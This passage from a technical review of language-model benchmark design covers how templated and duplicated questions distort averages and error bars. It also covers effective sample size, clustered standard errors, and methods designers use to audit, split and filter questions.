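Researchers can also measure the effect of duplicates by removing those a filter finds, instead of planting them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents training text translated into many languages, describes a comparison meant to confirm that removing flagged documents from the English sources has no measurable effect on later scores. The filter looks for shared sequences of 8 to 13 words, so such a result would show that the copies it finds matter little, but not how much reworded copies matter. The released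 translations are unfiltered, so any benchmark questions in the English sources may now also exist in other languages, where a search for English words won't find them.

Even a filter that found every semantic duplicate would probably leave some score inflation. A new murder mystery with different suspects and a different plot isn't a duplicate of any MuSR question, so a judge that compares one pair at a time could reasonably keep it. Yet the MuSR results suggest that training on a few hundred such stories could raise the score as much as training on duplicates does.

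## What repeats within a test do to averages and error bars

Repeats within a test can distort a result even when a system has never trained on similar questions, because they affect both the average and its margin of error.

### Averaging by question or by template

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions from 20 templates. Two templates supply 900 of the questions, and a system gets 98% of those right. The other 18 templates supply the remaining 100, and it gets 40% of those right on every template. The usual score counts each question equally:

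(900 × 98 + 100 × 40) / 1,000 = 92.2%.

Averaging within each template, and then across templates, gives

(2 × 98 + 18 × 40) / 20 = 45.8%.

The two large templates have a combined weight of 0.9 in the first average and 0.1 in the second.

The average by question is the right figure if the test has the same mix of questions as real use. If 90% of what people type into a film search has one of those two forms, they will get a right answer about 92% of the time. The average by template is better for judging how well a system handles different ways of asking, especially if the two templates have so many questions only because a program had many names to put in them. SimpleQuestions, for instance, has many birthplace questions, but that is little evidence of how often people want to know a birthplace.

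The average by template depends on what counts as a template. If the designer had split each of the two large templates into ten slightly different wordings, the test would have 38 templates and the average would rise to 70.5%, with no change in the answers. The average by template is also noisier in this example, because each small template has only five or six questions but makes up a twentieth of the score. Even if the templates are fixed, its 95% margin of error is about 8.6 points, compared with 1.3 for the average by question.

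Real benchmarks seldom show such a large gap. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can diagnose faults in building equipment from sensor readings. A program generated 5,180 of the questions from 118 rules written by engineers, about 44 per rule.

| Model | Average by question | Average by rule | Average by equipment type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
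| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 72.1 |

Air handling units account for 58% of the questions in the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.2% on them, so its score falls by almost 4 points when each type of equipment counts equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also swap places in the ranking. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) checks each answer against a list of statements. Counting every query equally, instead of every statement, raised its scores by about 3 points and left the ranking unchanged.

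### Effective sample size

As in the analysis of GSM-Symbolic, a score on n independent questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the chance of a right answer. Now suppose the questions come in groups of m, such as m fillings of one template, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of r. At r = 0, success on one question says nothing about the others in the group. At r = 1, the system gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Each question shares its group with m − 1 others, and each of those adds a covariance of r · p(1 − p), so the variance becomes

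p(1 − p)/n · [1 + (m − 1)r].

Survey researchers call the part in brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise score:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 50 from each of 20 templates, with p = 0.8 and r = 0.3. At these values, the system's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 64), or about 9.8 points. The usual formula, with n = 1,000, gives 2.5 points.

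Adding more questions to the same templates barely raises the effective sample size. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of templates divided by r, which here is 20 / 0.3, or about 67. Spreading the 1,000 questions over 200 templates of five would raise it to about 455 and cut the margin to 3.7 points.

Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to prompts that test whether a model gives harmful answers, which often come from a modest number of templates. With r = 0.1 and groups of 25, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. According to the paper, this figure is an approximation and shouldn't be used in statistical methods that need an exact count of independent trials.

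### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all groups are the same size, that r is the same in each, and that results on different templates are independent. If the groups differ in size, the sum of their squared sizes divided by n should replace m. In the example where two templates supply 900 of the 1,000 questions, the replacement for m is about 406 if each supplies 450, and with r = 0.3 the effective sample size would be about 8.

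The formula also treats the templates as a random sample from a much larger set of possible templates. If a reader only wants to know how the system would do on the same 20 templates with new names, differences between templates are no longer a source of error. The margin in the example is then about 2.1 points, slightly less than the usual formula gives. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues for the principle that the need to adjust for groups depends on how researchers drew the sample, and that correlation within groups isn't a sufficient reason to adjust. Designers rarely draw templates at random, so the wider margin is a rough guide to how the score might change with other templates.

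### Clustered standard errors

Researchers don't need to assume equal groups or choose a value for r if they have the individual results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. (This is Evan Miller of Anthropic, who had no part in WikiMovies.) Let s_ic be the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ the overall average. Then

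SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The added term compares every pair of questions in the same cluster. It is positive when both scores in a pair tend to be above average or both below.

Miller measured the difference on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions per passage, and MGSM has the same math problems in ten languages. The last column gives the effective sample size that these standard errors imply.

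| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP, but nearly three times the effective sample size. Of the three benchmarks, MGSM is the closest to a set of near-duplicates. Its ten translations of each problem together provide about as much information as three independent questions.

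### Fewer templates, same expected score

Correlation between questions makes a score less certain, but it doesn't raise the expected score, because that is just the average of the system's chance of answering each question correctly.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, whose school mathematics problems are made by filling templates with new names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from but keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same, and scored a small mathematics model on them. The last column shows how often the ordinary 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems.

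| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Interval contained the pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

In every row, the average over all draws was within 0.7 points of the pool score. A single test made from ten templates could easily be 10 points too high or too low, while the ordinary interval stayed about as narrow as before.

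The correlation within templates was about 0.74. This is much higher than in the worked example, partly because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck in a single attempt. With this value, the formula predicts that the standard deviation will be 2.8 times larger with ten templates than with 100, but it was about 3.5 times larger. The pool of templates was small, so a draw of 100 included a large share of them and varied less than a draw from an unlimited supply would. Qiu's correction for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

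Other kinds of group can matter far less. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation within projects was typically only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The average score also fell by 3 to 4 points because Qiu picked projects with equal probability, which gave tasks from small projects more weight than they have in the full benchmark.

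### Estimating the correlation

A wrong value of r can make the correction misleading. De Silva and colleagues put r at 0.896 for their equipment questions, which makes 5,180 questions equivalent to about 130. But for a model that scores 75%, an r that high would require accuracy to vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 41 points, and the standard deviations they report average 22 points. The margins of error they calculated directly from each rule's accuracy were 3.2 times wider than the ordinary ones, which implies an effective sample size of about 500, still only a tenth of the actual number of questions.

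Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and the worked example has only 20 templates. A common alternative is to resample whole clusters at random and measure how much the score varies, as the library *evalci* (2026) does. In Qiu's experiment, 95% intervals made this way contained the pool score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained it, because there was only one cluster to resample.

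Qiu got better results by estimating r from other data. For the mathematics problems, an estimate based on 15 separate source questions raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with fewer than 100 templates. For the programming tasks, Qiu estimated r from published results for earlier systems, which required no new data. But each estimate applies to a particular model and benchmark, and r varied considerably between the programming systems.

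In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true accuracy. Both ordinary and clustered confidence intervals missed that accuracy too often. They recommend instead a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own accuracy, assumes that these accuracies vary around an overall value, and estimates the overall value and the amount of variation together.

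### Comparing two systems

Two systems can sometimes be compared precisely even when each score has a wide margin of error. If both answer the same questions, researchers can subtract one system's result from the other's on each question and average the differences. This cancels out the effect of templates that are equally hard for both systems. The margin of error on the average difference depends on the correlation among the differences, which may be much lower than the correlation among either system's scores.

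In an example with plausible numbers, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. If each template produced 50 questions, and the differences on questions from the same template were correlated at 0.3, the test would need about 15,200 questions from just over 300 templates.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, shows why the correction for repeated prompts must fit the comparison being made. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so for comparing kinds of prompt, the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as about 407 independent ones. But because every model answered every prompt, grouping by prompt made comparisons between models more precise, and widening the error bars on those comparisons would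 have been a mistake.

When De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models on their equipment questions, treating every question as independent gave a p-value of 0.15, and treating each rule as one observation gave 0.51. Neither result was significant, but treating the questions as independent made the evidence for a difference look stronger than it was.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, the test was too small to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. Grouping the questions by subject raised the number of such pairs to six. That adjustment is debatable, because 14 clusters is a small number and the designers presumably didn't choose the subjects at random. Grouping by subject doesn't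 always make much difference either. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), it raised a standard error on MMLU only from 0.00402 to 0.00414.

### Reweighting a benchmark

Another check is to reweight the questions and see whether the ranking of models holds. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, did this for four benchmarks with 8 to 14 models each. They grouped prompts that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then set the weights based on these groups. Some models moved by as many as five places. However, one of their schemes kept only one prompt per group, and a test that small might reorder the models by chance.

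They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores changed by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks, and on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half the cases. Such changes can occur without repeated prompts. Even if ANLI's 1,200 test questions were all independent, random weights like these could move a score near 50% by about 6 points in either direction, so the swaps mainly show that the two models were almost tied.

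Ailem and colleagues found that results on different prompts were more alike than chance would produce. Their comparison shuffled each model's results separately, which also removes differences in difficulty, so a test with both easy and hard questions could give this result without any repeats. Prompts with similar meanings had clearly similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail, which they used to test summarizing. On ANLI, questions with similar meanings didn't tend to have similar results. Results did tend to be similar when people had given similar reasons for why a model got the questions wrong, such as a failure to add numbers. Results on questions that look unrelated can therefore be correlated, and grouping the questions by template would miss this.

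## How designers detect and prevent repeated questions

Designers can find most repeated questions before they publish a benchmark, using a few short programs and some checking by hand. Preventing repeats is harder because it means restricting what people write, which questions can go in the test set, or how long the test stays in use.

### An audit in eight steps

The detection methods from the earlier experiments fit together into one procedure:

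1. Normalize the text by putting every question in lower case and stripping the punctuation.
2. Replace names, numbers and dates with slots.
3. Count the distinct templates that remain and work out what share of the questions the largest one supplies.
4. List pairs of questions that share runs of words, pairs with similar embeddings, and pairs with the same answer.
5. Have a person or a language model judge whether each listed pair asks for the same thing.
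6. Link the confirmed pairs into groups, and put each whole group in a single set (training, development or test).
7. Run simple baselines on the result, such as a nearest-neighbour baseline and a partial-input baseline.
8. Publish scores for each group as well as the total, with clustered standard errors.

Replacing names can by itself reveal a lot of repetition. *CinePile* (2024), a benchmark of questions about film clips, used GPT-3.5 to replace names with pronouns in about 30,000 questions from three older datasets, including MovieQA. A question about why Rachel is hiding in the bedroom, for example, became one about why "she" is hiding there. After the replacement, only 17,575 different questions remained.

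Six film questions are enough to try out the procedure:

| | Question | Answer | Template after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Who directed Blade Runner? | Ridley Scott | who directed [film] |
| B | Who directed the film Blade Runner? | Ridley Scott | who directed the film [film] |
| C | Who directed Blade Runner in 1982? | Ridley Scott | who directed [film] in [year] |
| D | Who directed Jaws? | Steven Spielberg | who directed [film] |
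| E | What year did Jaws come out? | 1975 | what year did [film] come out |
| F | Whose thriller has a shark terrorizing Amity Island? | Steven Spielberg | whose thriller has a shark terrorizing [place] |

The six questions come from five templates, and the largest template supplies two questions. If the auditor treats B and C as rewordings of A's template, there are three templates and the largest supplies four questions. The auditor should state which rule was used to group the questions.

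For step 4, the program can compare trigrams, which are runs of three words. Two common measures are

Jaccard similarity = trigrams in both questions / distinct trigrams in either question,

containment = trigrams in both questions / trigrams in the shorter question.

A has two trigrams, "who directed blade" and "directed blade runner". C has both of these and two more, so the Jaccard similarity of A and C is 2/4 = 0.5 and the containment of A in C is 2/2 = 1. B shares neither trigram with A because it has "the film" between "directed" and "blade".

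Embeddings would almost certainly pair A with B. They would probably also pair A with D, even though the two have different answers, so a judge has to check the pairs. Embeddings might miss D and F, which share no words, but both appear in the list of questions with the same answer. The judge should confirm that A, B and C ask for one fact and that D and F ask for another, which gives three groups: A, B and C; D and F; and E alone.

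A designer who also wants a template-held-out split must keep A and D together because they share a template. This merges the first two groups, so five of the six questions must go in the same set. In large datasets too, each extra rule links more groups, and strict enough rules can leave one group that is too big to divide. Designers therefore have to choose which kinds of repetition matter most for their test.

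A baseline's score depends on how the questions are split. If B is in the test set and the other five questions are in training, a nearest-neighbour baseline finds A and answers correctly. If D and F are the test set, the same baseline can only return "Ridley Scott" or "1975", and gets both wrong. A system that recognizes templates and looks up facts in a knowledge graph would still get D right, because it learned from A which fact to look up for a "who directed" question. A partial-input baseline given only the words "Who directed" could answer "Ridley Scott" every time and be right on three of the four questions that begin that way.

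### Why similarity thresholds miss short questions

In *OMNIVCBENCH*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used trigrams to compare 6,077 test questions about figures in cell biology papers with about 548,000 training questions. They counted two questions as a match if the Jaccard similarity was at least 0.80 or the containment at least 0.90, and found no matches. These thresholds would catch A and C but miss A and B, which score zero on both measures.

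Short questions are the main weakness of such thresholds. Suppose someone replaces one word in the middle of a question with n words, none of whose trigrams occurs twice. The question has n − 2 trigrams, and the new word changes three of them, so

Jaccard similarity = (n − 5) / (n + 1).

If two ten-word questions differ by one word in the middle, they share 5 of their 11 distinct trigrams (three-word sequences), a Jaccard similarity of 0.45. With the same one-word change, Jaccard similarity reaches 0.80 only at 29 words, and containment, the share of one question's trigrams found in the other, reaches 0.90 only at 32. Changing the first or last word affects just one trigram, so Jaccard similarity reaches 0.80 at 11 words.

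Li and colleagues tested their method on altered copies of questions. It matched 98.2% of the copies to the originals when one word was deleted and 87.8% when one was replaced, which suggests that most of their questions are long. The same thresholds would do far worse on short questions, such as who directed a film. They note that the method doesn't detect paraphrases, and they claim only that they found no confirmed overlap. They also removed every training example whose source paper supplied a test question, which is better protection.

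Other designers set very different cutoffs. *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) uses a Jaccard similarity cutoff of 0.6, which removed seven questions. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues first removed questions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.77, which reduced the set from 3,095 to 2,871. They then compared the words directly, giving rare words more weight, and read every pair that scored above 0.4. This removed another 207 questions, including several about vehicle registration offices in India and several that asked in which episode of *South Park* something happens.

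An embedding cutoff of 0.77 and a word cutoff of 0.4 are on different scales, so it makes little sense to copy a cutoff from another benchmark. A designer can instead alter a few hundred of the benchmark's own questions, as Li and colleagues did, and count how many of the altered versions the method catches.

Designers can sometimes avoid thresholds by recording where each question came from. FictionalQA, a dataset of questions about invented events, records the fact behind each question. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) groups these questions by event, fact and answer, which puts 6,541 questions into 2,756 groups. Anyone who generates questions from a database could keep the same kind of record.

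### Asking writers for variety

Repetition is easiest to prevent while people are writing the questions. The designers of GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, told their paid writers not to reuse settings or templates. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, the designers enforced this rule by computing similarity scores between pairs of problems and giving the writers feedback.

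The rule seems to have worked fairly well. *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?* (2024) describes GSM8K as having few recurring templates, though it gives no count. But the writers could also adapt problems generated by GPT-3 or use them unchanged, which may have reintroduced some patterns. At least one pattern recurs in the age problems that Yang and colleagues found.

A rule for writers also can't control what others do with the questions after release. *TinyGSM* (2023), a set of training problems, includes some that a language model wrote as variants of GSM8K problems. The model was instructed to write ten similar problems at a time and to feel free to change the story and the quantities, which in effect turns a published problem into a template.

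In *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020) used quotas to try to guarantee variety. Their benchmark, QuAIL, has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 800 texts, 200 from each of four domains (fiction, news, blogs and personal stories). Every text has questions of the same nine types, including the order of events, causes, how long something took, what a character believes, and questions that the text doesn't answer. Each of the 36 combinations of domain and type therefore has about 400 questions, so a shortcut that works for one combination has little effect on the total score.

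Given a free choice, paid writers mostly produce simple factual questions, so enforcing the quotas took work. Rogers and colleagues paid two people per text $2.50 each to write a set of nine questions, which comes to about $4,000 before any checking. Students corrected the questions for the first 200 texts by hand, but they developed habits of their own. In a sample of their work, a quarter of the questions they had labelled as being about a character's qualities were actually about causes. For the other 600 texts, a program rejected questions that lacked suitable keywords, such as "before" or "after" for the order of events. This was faster, but it probably also made a question's type easier to recognize from its wording.

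Quotas don't remove every shortcut. *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020), a blog post about the benchmark by the same team, reports that always choosing the longest answer was right for 46.8% of the questions about causes, compared with 25% for guessing. The writers had apparently explained the right answers at more length than the wrong ones. The fault was easy to find because every question has a type label. The team also reworded 556 questions to share fewer words with the text, and BERT's accuracy on them was 36%, 17 points lower than on the originals.

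A third option is to have a program plan each question and people put it into words. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built 24,814 questions this way by chaining simple questions from existing datasets. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about who the first president was with one about who succeeded him. Seventeen workers wrote the final wording for 25 to 60 cents a question, about $11,000 in total.

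The benchmark's questions vary in wording but have only six underlying structures, and all two-step questions share one. A system that has learned to insert one answer into the next question can use that procedure on every two-step question. This skill goes beyond matching templates, but the benchmark provides little evidence of how well the system would handle questions with other structures, such as which of two presidents served longer. GrailQA has the same limitation within each of its logical forms.

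### Separating the parts of a question

The way MuSiQue's questions are built creates another kind of repetition. One simple question can be part of up to 100 longer ones, and the 24,814 questions have only 4,132 different answers, about six questions per answer. Two questions can therefore share most of their content even when they are worded differently.

Trivedi and colleagues count two questions as overlapping if they share a simple question, an answer to any of their simple questions, or a paragraph that supplies one of those answers. They split the data as follows:

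1. A program searches for a training set of the required size that overlaps as little as possible with the remaining questions.
2. It deletes every remaining question that still overlaps with the training set.
3. It divides what is left into development and test sets in much the same way, keeping the overlap between them small.

To measure the effect, they also made a version with an ordinary random split, keeping the same amount of training data and mix of two-, three- and four-step questions. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The table gives F1 scores for one system with the full input and two with part of it missing.

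| What the system can use | Careful split | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Question and 20 paragraphs | 42.3 | 87.3 |
| Question and one paragraph | 32.0 | 85.1 |
| 20 paragraphs, no question | 3.4 | 69.5 |

With the random split, a system that wasn't given the question scored 69.5. It had probably learned which paragraphs and answers came up in training, and looked for them among the 20 paragraphs. The two test sets contain different questions, so the random one may also be somewhat easier, but that alone could hardly explain such a high score without the question.

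Trivedi and colleagues also filtered out questions that a model could answer while skipping a step. Leaving out this filter raised the full system's score from 42.3 to 60.6, much less than the random split did. On this benchmark, at least, separating related questions lowered the score more than the filter did.

One drawback is that the program has to delete questions. Another is that the test is less like real use, because none of its answers occurs in training, while real users often ask about the same famous people and places. A few matches may still remain. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) excluded 22 of MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions because they matched a development question or one of its parts, though it may have used a broader matching rule than MuSiQue's designers did.

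### Removing questions after they are written

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) tests a filter that removes easy, contaminated and similar multiple-choice questions from a finished benchmark. A question counts as easy if seven models all answer it correctly with high confidence, and as contaminated if they all do so when shown only the answer options. To reduce the number of similar questions, the filter computes an embedding of each question with its options, groups questions whose embeddings are close together, and deletes a random half of each group.

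| Benchmark | Before | After | Easy | Contaminated | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 3,530 | 1,097 | 64.4% | 3.5% | 12.6% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 35.0% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 27.6% | 0% | 8.9% |

Most of the deleted questions were therefore removed for reasons other than similarity. The similarity filter seems accurate, since 93 of 100 removed questions that the researchers checked were similar to others. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks, so the deleted questions added little to the comparison.

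Deleting half of each group saves computing time but does little to correct an unbalanced test. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 within each template, halving every group leaves 500 questions and lowers the effective sample size from 64 to 500 / (1 + 24 × 0.3), or about 61. Almost no information is lost, but each template still supplies a twentieth of the score. To reduce a template's influence, the designer has to cut large groups more than small ones, for example by keeping the same number of questions from each.

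Other filters detect questions that models can answer without the source. CinePile's designers had several language models write about 300,000 questions from 86 templates, each a theme with an example question. They then gave three models only each question and its options. For example, a model hardly needs the film to answer what a bartender is using a shaker for. When several models answered correctly, the designers had another model explain how it could tell the answer, and used the explanation to rewrite the question, up to five times.

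Rewriting repaired about 90% of the weak questions in the test set, and the designers removed the remaining 80 or so. Rewriting keeps more questions than deleting does, but every attempt uses computing time, and a rewrite only has to stop one particular model from finding the answer to count as a success. It also doesn't reduce the repetition of themes, which still recur thousands of times across the dataset.

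For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026), seven of the researchers watched 61 films from start to finish and wrote 779 questions with four options each. Given only the question and the film's title and year, three leading models scored 39% to 41%. The researchers then removed questions until the three models scored about 25%, the level of random guessing, which left 628 questions.

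The size of the cut follows almost entirely from that target. If x is the number of removed questions and the models answer all of them correctly, then

(0.396 × 779 − x) / (779 − x) = 0.25, which gives x ≈ 152.

The designers removed 151 questions, so nearly all of those must have been ones that the models got right. The models' 25% score afterwards results from this selection, so it doesn't prove that they know nothing about the remaining questions. Better evidence comes from five other models, which scored between 20% and 27% on the final set when given only the question. However, most of these models are smaller and may have known less about the films already.

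The filter also changed what the benchmark measures, because it removed a larger share of the questions about symbolism and representation, which people often discuss online, than of the questions about visual details. The total score therefore gives other kinds of question more weight than the writers had planned.

### Does filtering skew the test?

Filtering out questions that current models answer correctly may produce a test of those models' particular weaknesses. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 45 that both get right. If the designer deletes the 60 that A got right, A scores 0 on the remaining 40 and B scores 15, or 38%, although they did equally well on the original 100.

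Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 45 that both get right. Deleting only those 45 treats A and B equally, since each now gets 15 of the remaining 55, or 27%. But a model C that wasn't used in the filtering may still have an advantage. If C also answered 60 correctly, including 40 of the deleted ones, it now gets 20 of 55, or 36%.

Rogers and colleagues cite PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning that its designers filtered using BERT. BERT did worse than GPT-2 on the finished test, though it does better than GPT-2 on many other benchmarks.

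The filtering used to build SimpleQA Verified may also have lowered the scores of the filter models and their successors. Haas and colleagues used wrong answers from three leading models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose between similar questions, and used the same three to make the final version harder. Of the 13 models they then tested, three scored significantly lower than on the original SimpleQA. GPT-4o, one of the filter models, dropped by 3.5 points, while Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dropped by 4.0 and 4.4. But no Gemini model's score changed significantly, and the designers also corrected answers and rebalanced the topics, so the filter may explain only part of the drop.

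Filtering questions with one type of model doesn't inevitably leave questions that are hard mainly for that type. Trivedi and colleagues filtered MuSiQue with transformers, so they also tested an older type of neural network on it. If the filter had mainly selected questions that are hard for transformers, the older network should have done relatively well. It scored 13.6, while the transformers scored between 42 and 50. This rules out a large bias in favor of the older type, but the test could miss a smaller one because the older network is much weaker in general.

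A question that models can answer without seeing the film is faulty whichever model answers it, so the objection is stronger against filters that remove questions models answer correctly with the full input. Those questions may have no fault, and deleting them just makes the test harder. Designers who want a harder test can limit the damage by naming the models used for filtering, leaving them out of rankings, and also reporting scores on a random sample of the unfiltered questions. SMART filtering keeps a random 10% of the easy questions so that designers can tell if later models lose the ability to answer them.

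### Replacing old questions with new ones

New questions solve the problem of old answers in training data for a while. If people write them, the designer has to pay for each new round, and scores on the new version aren't comparable with the old ones unless the same systems are tested on both. Bamman and colleagues instead chose films that are probably out of copyright so that the benchmark stays available and unchanged. That makes results easy to compare over the years, but it gives the answers more time to get into later models' training data.

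Generating new questions takes far less work, but a large set of questions can easily look more varied than it is. *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation* (2024) describes TemplateGSM, a set of 7,473,000 mathematics problems generated from 7,473 templates written by GPT-4, with 1,000 problems per template. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how reliably language models reason, adds names and objects to the 100 templates of GSM-Symbolic, which increases the number of possible problems but not the number of templates.

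Qiu measured a correlation of 0.74 for one model on GSM-Symbolic. At that correlation, the benchmark's 100 templates are equivalent to at most about 135 independent questions (100 / 0.74), no matter how many problems a program generates from them.

New questions from an old generator may also be familiar to a model in ways that a search for duplicates can't detect. The unseen half of the MuSR murder mysteries, for example, was probably familiar to a model that had trained on the other half. A designer who renews a generated test should therefore replace some of the templates or the generator itself, and keep the replacements private until the systems have been tested. Scoring questions from the old and new templates separately would then show whether practice on the old ones carries over to the new ones.

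### Where templates are still the better choice

Templates remain useful for finding out why a system fails. If two questions differ in only one respect, a difference in the answers is much easier to explain than if people had written the questions independently. *ExpHarness* (2026), which presents a way for models to learn from experience, uses GSM-Symbolic for this purpose, much as Miller and colleagues used WikiMovies.

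When a test measures the difference between two conditions on the same templates, those that are equally easy in both cancel out, as they do when two systems are compared on the same questions. Repetition therefore distorts this difference less than it distorts a total score.

Templates also provide question labels that are expensive to get in other ways. Rogers and colleagues had to pay writers and check their work to label each QuAIL question by type, and they were surprised that emrQA came without such labels. emrQA's designers could have recorded each question's template automatically, which would have let anyone calculate scores by template or test models on held-out templates.
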